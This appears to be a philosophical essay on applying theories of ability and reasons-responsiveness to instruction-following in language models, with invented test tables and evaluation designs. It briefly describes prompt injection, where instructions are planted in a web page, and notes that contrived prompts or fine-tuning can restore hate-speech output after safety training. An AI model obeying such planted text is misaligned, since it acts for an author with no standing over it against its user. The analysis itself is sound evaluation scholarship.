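# Rational capacities and responsiveness to reasons as models of instruction-following in AI systems

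## Abilities, dispositions and instructions: the terms of the question

In artificial intelligence, instruction-following means that a system does what someone has told it to do in ordinary language. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It is hard to tell whether such a model does what an instruction asks because of the instruction, or only produces text that happens to fit. Philosophers of action have long argued over the human counterpart of this problem, which is what it takes for a person to be able to act for a reason.

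Suppose a user asks a model how vaccines work and adds "Answer in three sentences," but the model writes five. The transcript alone does not show whether it could have written three. Perhaps nothing in the network counts sentences, or perhaps something does but a habit of long answers overrode it this time. The software chooses each token partly at random, so another run of the same prompt might have produced three. Or the company that runs the service may have told the model, in a hidden prompt, to end every medical answer with two sentences of caution, in which case five is arguably what it ought to have written. These explanations differ on what the model would have done under other conditions, which is a question that theories of ability address.

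### Powers that need not show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. The power to speak French is therefore an ability, but the power to understand a French sentence is not, because understanding is not typically an action. Taken strictly, the definition also excludes anything that is not an agent, and most philosophers doubt that present models are agents. But people ordinarily describe non-agents as able to do things too. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, collects sentences about enzymes that are not able to digest certain proteins and a warmer atmosphere that is able to hold more moisture. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, likewise ask what models can do while staying neutral on whether they are agents.

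Abilities can be general or specific. A trained tennis player with no court or racquet still has the general ability to serve. When she is on the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability, because she has everything she needs to serve. Similarly, a model may have the general ability to keep to a sentence limit but lack the specific ability in a given conversation, for instance because the conversation is longer than the model can take in and the software has dropped the message that set the limit.

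A disposition is a property that shows itself under certain conditions and can be present without showing. A fragile glass is fragile while it sits in a cupboard, and it stays fragile when someone stuffs it with packaging so that a blow would not break it. The packaging is a mask, a factor that stops a disposition from showing while leaving it in place. Abilities can have masks too. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that a person who steps onto a shaky boat does not lose the ability to do a handstand, though she would fall over if she tried one there. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that catches every harmful output of a model. The model keeps its general ability to write such text, although the model and filter together lack it. Software that adds a two-sentence disclaimer to every answer would also be a mask, since the user would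 see five sentences when the model wrote three.

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. Reasons differ from causes, although a reason can also be a cause. If a user is reading on a phone between meetings, that is a reason to give a short answer. The random number that the software drew when it picked the answer's fourth word helped to cause the answer, but it is not a reason for doing or believing anything.

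### How a model comes to follow instructions

Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. At this stage the network only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, here instructions paired with good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward in a further round of training. In use, the model receives everything as one run of text. The system instruction comes first, written by the developer or the company deploying the model, and the user often never sees it. User instructions arrive in the messages below it. Developers commonly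 train models to give the system instruction precedence where the two conflict. All of this training shapes the model's outputs without specifying the internal process that produces them. For example, if raters like answers that respect a length limit, the model becomes more likely to produce such answers.

### If the model tried

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis, which says that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. G. E. Moore proposed a version in 1912 with "chose" in place of "tried", and later writers changed the verb because people do many things without first choosing to. The analysis gets many everyday cases right, but it has trouble with a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have sunk it if she tried, yet presumably she had the ability all along. A defender can answer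 that the analysis is about specific ability only. Vetter and Jaster point out that this defender must also accept that if you reach for a coin and it slips, you lacked, at that moment, the specific ability to pick it up.

A model that writes five sentences on one occasion has not thereby been shown to be unable to write three. A single three-sentence answer would also prove little about its ability, because even a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime, as the philosopher Anthony Kenny observed.

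Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to models with these problems in mind. Their crude version is that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The full version starts from a fixed standard of success at a task. The model is able to do the task if and only if, under some set of background conditions (such as the phrasing of the prompt and the method of drawing tokens), the following holds reliably across many instances of the task: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the output succeeds.

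For models, the condition "best explained by its being directed at the task" plays the role that trying plays for people. They offer a behavioural test for it, in which the output must change when a task-relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when only irrelevant parts change. In their example, a model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" may be adding. If the prompt also contains "Whatever I ask, output 57", it probably isn't, and swapping 23 for 24 would show this because the answer would still be 57.

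The test carries over to sentence limits. Here are five invented models, with the number of sentences each one writes.

| Model | Told two | Told three | Told four | Told three, in other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Models B, C and E all give the original user five sentences. B's output varies with the limit but is always two sentences over, so B tries and fails. C's output doesn't depend on the limit, and E's looks like noise. D satisfies the user by coincidence. Only A both tries and succeeds. B might still have the ability, since its attempts may succeed under other background conditions, such as a prompt that has it number its sentences.

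Read literally, the test requires exactly the same output after an unimportant change. This works for arithmetic, but explanations of vaccines are worded differently on every run, so here the test has to compare sentence counts instead. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, including translation, any change to the input matters. Behaviour cannot distinguish two capabilities that coincide under all conditions, and it never fully settles which explanation of an output is best. They expect that some cases will require examining the network's internals.

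Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure follows from the definition. The evaluator runs many instances of the task under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set of conditions. This account explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models far less likely to write hate speech, yet suitably contrived prompts or a little more fine-tuning will bring it back. On their reading, the training changes how often the model tries, but it remains true that the model would reliably succeed if it tried.

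### Someone who cannot try

In the 1960s, Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised an objection that most philosophers took to be decisive against the conditional analysis. In Lehrer's example, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would take one if he tried, but he cannot bring himself to try. The conditional is true of him, yet he is unable to take a sweet.

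Vetter and Jaster give the example of a woman in a coma that stops her from having any mental states but leaves intact the mechanisms that would carry her from one mental state to the next. If she set about adding 279 and 315, she would get the right answer, yet in a perfectly good sense she is unable to add them. They argue that a disposition can survive when its trigger is permanently blocked, whereas an able agent must be able to supply the trigger herself.

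Defenders have tried several repairs. Michael Fara holds that a thing has no disposition to respond to conditions it cannot be in, so a rubber ball nailed to the wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke finds this hard to believe, since the ball's bounciness surely does not depend on a nail. Chisholm himself added the requirement that nothing causally rules out the person's trying. Kittle's counterexample is a woman with a 0.01 per cent chance of getting a phone call telling her that she has won a car. Before the call comes, it is causally possible that she will shortly confirm her prize, but it is not in her power to do so. Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan (2017) require that the action be "practically available", meaning roughly that the person could reasonably decide in favour of it. Kittle replies that Lehrer's man might not know about his phobia,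 in which case he could decide in favour of the sweet and still be unable to reach for it.

Kittle's diagnosis of why the repairs keep failing is persuasive. Philosophers settled on "try" because trying to do something is acting, described in a way that leaves open whether one succeeds. Asking whether someone can try is therefore asking about ability again, and whatever extra condition answers that question is what actually explains the ability.

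Harding and Sharadin rely on a much thinner notion of trying, but they meet the same difficulty. If training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, we would want to say that it had lost the ability. Yet it might well still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. They suggest borrowing the notion of practical availability and measuring it by the probability of the relevant outputs. This gives the right verdict on this model, but it makes ability depend less on what the model would do if it tried and more on what it is likely to do, much as one would expect from Kittle's diagnosis.

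This gap matters little for most of Harding and Sharadin's purposes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon should look at its best attempts and ignore the rest. But the gap is central to instruction-following, because the instruction is supposed to make the model try. Suppose a model keeps to three sentences whenever its output is directed at that limit, but its output is directed at the limit in only one conversation out of ten. The procedure discards the other nine answers and counts the model as able, subject to Harding and Sharadin's warning about models that try only in a narrow range of cases. A user who received those nine answers would not agree that the model can follow the instruction. Redescribing the task as "following length limits" does not help, because the evaluator would still discard the answers that ignored the limit.

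Instruction-following competence is the standing ability to do what an instruction specifies because the instruction specifies it, as distinct from success on one occasion. The nine discarded answers are evidence against such an ability. A better model for this competence may be the abilities that Vetter and Jaster use to challenge trying-based theories in general. For example, a person who can read will take in the advertisements she walks past even while trying to ignore them, because the text triggers her ability to read. In the philosophy of action, Michael Smith's account of rational capacities and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsiveness to reasons both start from what a person responds to rather than from her trying. Fischer and Ravizza's account also separates recognising a reason from acting on it.

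### How an instruction gives a reason

If competence means responding to an instruction as a reason, we need an account of how a line of text can be a reason. In *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011), the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes three ways in which one person can give another a reason for action. The first is to point out a reason that already exists, as when a colleague mentions that your train leaves in ten minutes. Enoch calls this purely epistemic. The second is to change the facts so that a conditional reason comes into force. A shop that raises the price of milk gives its customers a reason to buy less, because they already had reason to economise if milk became expensive. Bix (2012), in *On (Not) Explaining Law's Reason-Giving Power*, quotes Enoch's phrase for the reason that such a change triggers, "a preexisting conditional reason". The third is simply to ask. In Enoch's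 example from *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), you have no reason to read a mediocre draft on a topic that does not interest you until he asks you to read it. He calls this robust reason-giving and explains it by the asker's complex intentions together with background norms.

Instructions to a model can work in all of these ways. A user who writes "My screen only fits three sentences" points out a reason for brevity. If the system instruction is to reply in the user's language, a user who switches to Spanish triggers a reason to reply in Spanish. "Answer in three sentences", with no explanation, looks like plain asking.

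Philosophers disagree about whether a request itself creates a reason to comply. According to Weltman, most hold that making a request exercises a special normative power. He argues instead that a request gives a reason merely by revealing relevant information, such as what the requester wants. The disagreement matters for experiments. If Weltman is right, a reliable note saying that the user prefers three sentences should influence a competent model exactly as much as the user's own request would. If asking adds something beyond the information, the request should have some force of its own, even when it seems to serve no purpose.

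On either view, other considerations can outweigh the reason an instruction gives. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* defines a request as an attempt to create and communicate a non-obligatory reason. The attempt can fail, and even if it succeeds, the recipient may decline to act on the reason. Suppose a user asks for three sentences on taking two medicines together, but the model needs a fourth to say that the combination is dangerous. The request still counts in favour of brevity, but the danger outweighs it. An instruction can also lack authority. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains the line "Answer in three sentences", the page's writer has no standing to direct the model, so the line is only text to summarise. A model that obeyed every command in its input would therefore not be competent at following instructions. Attackers exploit models that make this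 mistake by planting instructions in documents, a technique known as prompt injection.

This affects what an experimenter should vary. A change to a prompt is relevant if it alters what the model ought to do, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing "Answer in three sentences" to "Answer in four sentences" is relevant, but rewording the request usually is not. Moving the instruction from the user's message into the web page is also relevant, even though its words stay the same.

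## Michael Smith's account of rational capacities

In a 1977 paper on weakness of will, the philosopher Gary Watson describes a woman who takes another drink even though it will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. He gives three versions of the case. The reckless drinker knows the risk and thinks the drink is worth it. The weak drinker thinks she ought to stop but drinks anyway because she lacks self-control. The compulsive drinker also thinks she ought to stop, but her desire to drink is irresistible.

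People usually blame the reckless and the weak drinker and excuse the compulsive one. Watson doubts that we can justify this by saying that only the compulsive drinker was unable to resist, because the weak drinker's will was so weak at the time that she seems to have been unable to resist too. He appeals instead to a social standard. The weak drinker has less self-control than we normally expect people to acquire, while the compulsive drinker's desire would defeat even someone who met that standard. Watson thinks that even if the weak drinker could not have resisted, we may still hold her responsible if she was capable of developing normal self-control.

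Someone evaluating a language model could use Watson's answer and compare the model's failure with what similar models usually manage. That would show whether the model is below standard, but not whether it could have followed the instruction.

Smith (2003), in *Rational Capacities*, wants to find the difference in the individual. On his view, someone who has a rational capacity but fails to exercise it is responsible for the failure, and someone who lacks the capacity is not. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, describe the two capacities he has in mind. The first is the capacity to form the correct belief in response to the available evidence, which the reckless drinker fails to exercise. The second is the capacity to desire in accordance with that belief, which the weak drinker fails to exercise and the compulsive drinker lacks. To explain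 how a drinker can have a capacity without exercising it, Smith asks what she would do if the situation were slightly different, rather than what she would do if she tried, as on the conditional analysis.

### Four versions of John

Smith develops his answer through a case with less at stake, which Hieronymi (2007) follows step by step in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*. During a philosophical argument, John's opponent asks him a crucial question. John thinks carefully but does not find an answer that supports his side until later that night. In one version, he learns the answer from some papers at home, with a feeling of "Now I see!" Smith calls him Ignorant John. In another version, the answer comes to him on the drive home, with a feeling of "Oh dear! Of course!" Smith calls him Blanking John. Smith thinks that Blanking John could have given the answer during the argument but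 Ignorant John could not, and he then looks for what makes this true.

Libertarians about free will hold that a free agent's past and the laws of nature leave more than one future open to her. They would look for a possible world (a complete way things might have been) with exactly the same history and laws as ours in which Blanking John answers. Smith instead starts by allowing small differences in history and laws and seeing how far he can get. He reasons that if the capacity required John to answer in a world with exactly our history and laws, this would emerge during the analysis.

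Smith next proposes that the two men differ in how far our world is from one in which they answer. Ignorant John would need to have learned more beforehand, so a world in which he answers has to differ from ours a good deal, whereas one in which Blanking John answers could be almost the same as ours. Smith rejects this proposal by supposing that Blanking John blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist takes a bigger change than removing Ignorant John's ignorance, so the proposal would wrongly give Ignorant John the stronger claim to having been able to answer.

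Smith tries to fix this by ignoring everything that could affect what the two men think except the relevant properties of their brains, which excludes the scientist, and only then comparing distances. But Fluky John also comes up with the answer without reading anything, in a random flash that leaves him feeling "Why on earth did that occur to me!" The change to Ignorant John's brain that would give him such a flash might be smaller than the change that would stop Blanking John from blanking, in which case comparing distances would again give the wrong result.

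Smith concludes that these proposals fail because each relies on a single possible success. He writes that capacities show up in "whole rafts of possibilities". If Blanking John could have answered his opponent's question, he could also have answered it in other words, or a slightly different question, or the same question a little later. So Smith holds the relevant properties of the brain fixed, varies the question, and compares the answers across many nearby worlds. Blanking John answers correctly, while Ignorant John and Fluky John systematically fail. From this pattern Smith "triangulates" back to the question that John missed. Because Blanking John answers correctly in so many similar cases, there must also be a nearby world in which he answers that question correctly, and this is the sense in which he could have answered it.

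Smith adds the common-structure condition. Suppose a man's brain had a separate part for each question, each part gave one answer to one exact wording, and the parts had nothing in common. He would get every question right but would not have the capacity. One reason to accept the condition is that triangulation depends on it. If every answer has its own cause, thirty-nine right answers are no evidence about the fortieth.

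### The drinker's emotions

Smith then returns to the reckless drinker, who wrongly believes that the drink is worth the risk. To find out whether she has the capacity to believe otherwise, he sets aside everything except the relevant properties of her brain and asks whether she would form the right belief in response to a range of similar evidence. If she would, and one structure explains why, she has the capacity.

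This is not enough for blame, because something else might have produced the belief, such as self-hatred that she can neither acknowledge nor get rid of. Smith therefore runs the same counterfactuals again with her emotions included. If she forms the right beliefs without the self-hatred but not with it, the self-hatred explains her belief and she should not be blamed. If she forms the right beliefs in both cases, she held the wrong belief because she failed to exercise her capacity. There may be a further reason for this failure, for instance that she did not think of certain past experiences. But if she is to blame, Smith holds, the explanation must end in a capacity that she had and did not exercise. At some point she "simply blanked", and any further explanation would have to come from brain science.

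A similar test, applied to desires instead of beliefs, should separate the weak drinker from the compulsive one. We could vary the drink, the company or the hour, and ask whether the drinker's desires would match her judgement that she ought to stop. If they usually would, she was weak on this occasion, but if her desire for a drink would almost always be stronger, she looks compulsive.

### From John to a model

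Smith's procedure is in some ways easier to carry out on a language model than on John. The model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same while the model answers, correspond to the relevant properties of John's brain. An evaluator can start any number of fresh conversations with the same weights and change the prompt each time, and so can actually ask the model the similar questions that John faces only in a thought experiment.

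The second run also has a counterpart. Suppose a user asked for three sentences at the end of a conversation containing two hundred pages of documents, and the model wrote five. The evaluator tries variants of the request in short, clean conversations, then again with the documents restored. If the model keeps to the limits in the short conversations but exceeds them in the long ones, the long context explains the failure, much as self-hatred explained the drinker's belief. If it keeps to them in both, it has the capacity and failed to exercise it that time. She could test the effect of pressure in the same way, by restoring earlier messages in which the user complained that the answers were too short.

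Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, gives a case that shows why the second run matters. Blanking Johanna is like Blanking John, except that she is chronically shy in front of one particular philosopher and chokes whenever he is around. He is in the audience when someone asks her the question, but his train was late and he nearly missed her talk, so in many nearby worlds he is absent and she answers well. Yet it seems wrong to say that she was able to answer with him there. In Whittle's terms, she has the "global" ability to answer such questions but lacks the "local" ability to answer them in his presence.

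Whittle complains that Smith gives no rule for deciding which circumstances to set aside. Smith counts some obstacles as masking an ability and others as removing it. For example, he would say that a device in a man's brain, ready to stop him from changing his mind, only masks his ability to do otherwise. Why not say the same of Johanna's shyness? We can also ask whether the long context masks the model's ability to follow the instruction or removes it, and I see no general way to decide such cases.

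 The practical course is to report both runs. A lawyer who uses the model on long contracts needs to know about the second.

Because the software chooses tokens partly at random, an evaluator can also send exactly the same prompt again to see how often the model succeeds on it. Daniel Dennett and Christopher Taylor, whom Whittle quotes, call looking at precisely the same case again and again "utterly uninformative" about abilities. That is true of a machine that always does the same thing, but a model's answers can vary. If the model writes three sentences in nine runs out of ten, the five-sentence answer was an unlucky draw. If it fails in all ten, the problem probably lies in how it handles that prompt. In a similar case that Whittle discusses, a glass reliably bounces when it lands in one particular way because it has a strong spot, but it is still fragile.

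Running a model on the same prompt repeatedly allows a check on Smith's triangulation. John heard his question only once, so nobody could test the inference from the similar questions to the one he missed. If a model handles all the variants but fails the original prompt on every run, it still has the general ability to keep to a limit, but the inference that it could easily have succeeded on that prompt is wrong.

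However, resampling is no substitute for changing the prompt. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, every answer has some chance of appearing, so even a model whose output does not depend on the limit will eventually write three sentences. The libertarian wanted something close to this, a different outcome from the same past, but it is no better evidence of a capacity than Fluky John's flash. A model that writes three sentences whatever the user asks for would also pass every rerun.

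### Forty variants of one instruction

In an invented example, the original prompt asks how vaccines work and adds "Answer in three sentences." An evaluator writes forty variants and runs each one once in a fresh conversation.

Twenty of the variations are irrelevant, so three sentences is still the right length. Twelve reword the request, four put it before the question, and four ask about antibiotics instead of vaccines. The other twenty are relevant, and each calls for a length other than three sentences. Twelve change the number. In four, the user asks for a six-sentence summary of a web page that contains the line "Answer in three sentences." In the other four, the user withdraws the limit and asks for a single sentence. A model that always wrote three sentences would pass all twenty irrelevant variations and none of the relevant ones.

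The evaluator tests four models, which are not the ones in the earlier table.

| Model | Original prompt | Irrelevant variants passed | Relevant variants passed | Closest case | Smith's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Blanking John | Has the capacity, if one structure explains the passes |
| B | Fails | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Ignorant John | Lacks it |
| C | Passes | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Fluky John | Lacks it |
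| D | Passes | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | The man with a separate part for each question | Lacks it |

Someone who tried only the original prompt would prefer C to A and would see no difference between A and B. Someone who also tried the variants would prefer A to C and would see that A and B differ. Using the variants also avoids a problem with Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which discards outputs that were not directed at the task, because an answer that ignores the limit counts here as a failure.

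Model D has a perfect score because its developers foresaw all forty-one prompts and stored a separate answer to each. On Smith's account, D lacks the capacity to follow instructions, because it has nothing to draw on when a user asks for something new. A forty-second prompt might reveal this, such as a request for three sentences ending with a question. But the developers could store an answer to that too, and no finite list of prompts can rule out a larger store. The verdict on A is provisional for the same reason, since its thirty-eight passes might come from thirty-eight stored answers. Finding out whether they do may require tests for a shared structure inside the network.

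Those tests would need a more precise condition than Smith's. He excludes the extreme case in which the causes of the answers have nothing in common, but a real network might use one process for limits written as words and another for limits written as digits, and also memorise some common answers. It is unclear from his wording whether that counts as one structure or several.

### How near and how many

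Suppose a fifth model passes twenty-six of the forty variants. Smith sets no threshold, so his account does not determine whether the model has the capacity. Whittle follows David Manley and Ryan Wasserman in thinking that the required proportion depends on context. The standard for fragility on a building site differs from the standard in a china shop, and a fast runner in the playground may be slow at the Olympics. Twenty-six passes might likewise be enough for casual conversation but far too few for software that prints the answers on a small screen.

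It is harder to say how similar a variant must be. Whittle points out that Smith does not specify which possible worlds matter. Suppose the evaluator adds forty variants in which the limit appears halfway through a long document, and A passes only seven of them. A's score falls from thirty-eight out of forty to forty-five out of eighty, although A has not changed. She could also raise the score by adding thirty trivial rewordings. "A has the capacity to follow length limits" is therefore incomplete until she says which variations she means and how she weighted them. The account still has content, because A does well and B does badly on any reasonable choice of short, clear prompts. But two evaluators can disagree about a model's capacity while agreeing about everything it does, and measurements of how sensitive real models are to wording have the same problem.

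### Possibility without control

Hieronymi allows that Smith may have correctly described the difference between the Johns, but she doubts that blame should depend on it. If blame is a kind of punishment, it seems fair only when the person had a real opportunity to avoid it. Smith has shown that Blanking John might easily have answered, but not that it was up to him whether he did.

She compares John's blanking to a heart attack. If I have a heart attack but in many similar worlds I do not, and the structure of my cardiovascular system explains why, then I had the capacity, in Smith's sense, not to have it. It does not follow that I had any control over it. Blanking John is worse off, because my heart attack may at least have causes that I could have done something about, whereas on Smith's account only brain science explains why John blanked, and he had no means of preventing it.

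Blame might instead be a reaction to how much regard a person shows for others, as when we resent someone's selfishness. On this view Smith's condition seems to be the reverse of the right one, because a drinker who would undervalue her obligations in every similar situation gives us more reason for resentment than one who did so only once. Hieronymi claims more broadly that people can face legitimate moral demands they cannot yet meet, just as a singer improves because someone expects more of her than she can do.

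Most of this does not matter for ascribing competence. An evaluator wants to explain Model A's failure and predict what it will do next time, and Smith's counterfactuals are the right kind of evidence for that. She does not need to decide whether it would be fair to punish the model. Hieronymi's point about slips even supports using the counterfactuals this way. If a person's failure would not recur in similar situations, it is weak evidence of their lasting attitudes, and A's failure is likewise weak evidence of how it will handle the next length limit.

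The heart attack example leaves a difficulty. A healthy heart keeps beating properly under many conditions because of one underlying structure, but its capacity to do so is not a rational one. Whether a capacity is rational must therefore depend on the variations and the responses to them. In Smith's account, the person's beliefs change with the evidence. The relevant variants in the test of the models are similar, because they change what the model ought to do. But a thermostat also follows its dial across many settings because of one structure, and nobody thinks that it takes the dial as a reason. Smith can answer that a thermostat has no beliefs or desires. The forty variants do not settle whether a language model has them, or anything close enough.

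Control also matters to the user practically, because she cannot learn from A's good record how to prevent the next failure. A's developers are better placed because they can examine and alter the network, so the "brain science" at which Smith's explanations stop is at least open to them.

### Keeping to a decision

Cohen and Handfield accept much of Smith's account but argue that it leaves out a capacity they call resolve. They begin with Frank Jackson's example of Rosemary, who is pregnant and whose moral and religious beliefs lead her to conclude that an abortion would be wrong. She decides to have one anyway, but at the clinic she changes her mind, largely from fear of pain. She ends up doing what she judged best, yet she seems weak-willed because she acted out of fear and her judgement played no part.

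A right result can therefore occur without the corresponding capacity. Cohen and Handfield also imagine a man who has learned to recite pi to 167 decimal places. On the day of a competition, his nervous benefactor takes over his vocal cords by remote control and makes him produce the right digits. The man has the capacity to recite them but is not exercising it. The same would be true of a model if other software cut every answer to the length the user had asked for. The model might be able to keep to the limit, but its answers would not be evidence of that. An evaluator has to remove that software before counting any passes.

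Cohen and Handfield think Rosemary's failure at the clinic is that she does not stick to her decision. They give a more ordinary example, a diner who finds it hard to choose and finally orders salmon. As other dishes go past, he is repeatedly tempted to think that one of them would have been better. His judgement may be excellent each time, but if he acts on it he will keep changing his order. Resolve is the capacity to stop deliberating, whether to reach a decision or to keep to one.

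A long task calls for more resolve than answering a single question, which takes little. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools, to convert three hundred photographs to a new format. The agent must keep the originals, put the date in each file name, and check that every new file opens. The user does not say how to write the dates. Cohen and Handfield distinguish several situations in which people might change their minds, and all of them can arise in this task.

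Nothing favours one date format over another, so the agent has to pick one. If it reopens the question at every file, it will leave the folder in a mess. The agent may also be tempted to put off the checks, because at each step a delay may seem harmless, just as starting tomorrow instead of today seems harmless to a would-be jogger. In both situations the agent should keep to its plan. But if the converter turns out to be ruining the colours, the agent's reasons have changed, and it should stop and reconsider, since carrying on would be stubborn.

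A test of resolve would therefore introduce changes partway through a task, only some of which give the agent a reason to change its plan. The forty variants cannot do this because each conversation ends almost immediately. Model A could pass thirty-eight of them and still be using three date formats by the fiftieth photograph.

It is not always clear when an agent ought to reconsider. Richard Holton, on whose work Cohen and Handfield draw, suggests that it is rational to tend not to reconsider when one's judgement is likely to be worse than when one decided, and to tend to reconsider when circumstances turn out importantly different from what one expected. Cohen and Handfield object that both conditions can hold at once. This could easily happen late in a long task, when a crowded context has made the agent's judgement less reliable and it has just discovered a problem with the converter.

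Holton justifies resolve by its benefits. Cohen and Handfield tentatively suggest that it is part of being an agent, at least for creatures like us, whose temptations vary and whose reasoning takes time. A model's situation may be different, because the original instruction usually remains in its input. The model could work out the same plan afresh at every step, and from outside this would look like resolve. An evaluator could use the date format to tell the two apart, because the instruction does not specify it. The evaluator would edit the record of the agent's earlier steps to show a different format from the one the agent chose. If the agent uses the edited format in later files, it is carrying an earlier decision forward. If it returns to the original format, it is probably making the same choice again each time.

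## Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsiveness to reasons

Smith explains a failure by asking what the person could have done instead. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think that responsibility does not depend on whether the person could have done something else, and they draw on a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones has decided to shoot a man. Black wants the man dead too and would prefer Jones to act on his own, but fears that Jones will waver. So Black secretly arranges to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones never wavers. He shoots the man for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

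Jones seems responsible for the shooting, although Black's arrangements meant that he could not have avoided it. Philosophers still dispute the example, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), it led many of them to stop looking for control in the alternatives open to a person. Fischer distinguishes regulative control, the power both to do something and to refrain from it, from guidance control, which is control over what one actually does and requires no alternative. Jones has only guidance control over the shooting, and Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires nothing more. Cyr, in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, mentions another attraction of this view. People could still be responsible for what they did even if physicists discovered that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, which might mean that nobody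 could ever have done otherwise.

### The process that produced the action

Guidance control is supposed to consist in responding to reasons, but it is hard to see how Jones does that when Black would ensure that he shot regardless of what reasons there were. If the victim's small daughter had run into the room, for example, Jones might have seen a reason to put the gun down, but Black would then have stepped in and Jones would have fired anyway.

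Fischer and Ravizza solve the problem by looking only at the process that actually produced the shot, which they call the mechanism. Black did nothing, so he is not part of it. The mechanism is, roughly, Jones's own deliberation. They hold that deliberation fixed, leave Black out and change the reasons. If the same deliberation would have led Jones to lower the gun when he saw the child, then it was responsive to reasons, and Jones had this kind of control over the shot even though he could not have avoided it.

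A similar arrangement would be easy to build in software. Suppose a company runs a model behind a checking program that rewrites any answer that is not three sentences long. A user asks for three sentences and the model writes three, so the program leaves the answer alone. The user would have received three sentences whatever the model wrote, but that is no reason to deny the model credit. To find out whether it deserves credit, an evaluator should switch the program off and ask for a different number of sentences.

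Smith would run much the same test on Jones, since he also sets outside interference aside, but he would conclude that Jones could have refrained from shooting. Fischer and Ravizza think the test shows only how Jones acted, not that he could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open which of them is right. For an evaluator, the two accounts differ mainly in which answers they help her examine. Smith's examples are failures, so his account suits a model that writes five sentences when it should have written three. Fischer and Ravizza's account applies just as well to successes. If the model correctly writes three sentences, she can ask whether the process that produced them would have produced something else had the instruction been different.

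That process can also be narrower than anything Smith holds fixed. A model given a three-sentence limit in the prompt might use the limit to produce its answer, or it might reproduce a memorised passage that happens to be three sentences long. The weights are the same in both cases, but on Fischer and Ravizza's account, only the first answer comes from a mechanism that responds to the limit.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

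In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) reject two simpler standards before settling on their own. A mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if, were it to operate when there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise. This standard is too demanding. Watson's weak drinker does not meet it, because she keeps drinking even though she knows she has sufficient reason to stop, yet people still blame her.

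Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person does otherwise because there is sufficient reason to. This requirement is too weak. McKenna, in *Reasons Reactivity & Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005), discusses a woman whose decision whether to help a man would change only if he were wearing a baseball cap. Even if the cap were a sufficient reason in some odd circumstances, her sensitivity to it would hardly show that she grasps the reasons for helping people. Adding more situations of the same sort does not solve the problem, because she would be just as strange if her decision would also change when he had been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

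Fischer and Ravizza's own standard, moderate reasons-responsiveness, distinguishes two powers. Receptivity is the power to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the power to act on recognised reasons. A mechanism is moderately responsive if it is regularly receptive and at least weakly reactive.

Regular receptivity requires a range of possible situations in which the same mechanism operates and the person recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give the example of a concert ticket that you buy for $50. Suppose you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless you had an explanation that made sense of the difference, your grasp of prices would be too erratic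 for you to be responsible for buying the ticket. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer who asks the person about such cases and checks that the pattern in the answers is intelligible and in touch with reality. They do not require perfection, since everyone overlooks some reasons.

Weak reactivity is much easier to satisfy, because it requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason.

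Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the person's own. According to Cyr, this means the person must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world. She must also accept that other people may fairly resent her, or be grateful to her, for how she uses her agency. Her view of herself in these respects must be appropriately based on the evidence. Fischer and Ravizza call this taking responsibility for the mechanism.

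### Why one reaction is supposed to be enough

Fischer and Ravizza require a whole pattern of recognition but only one reaction. They defend this difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. Reasons differ in content, so a person may understand some and miss others. But Fischer and Ravizza think the ability to turn a recognised reason into a choice is a single general power that doesn't vary with the reason's content.

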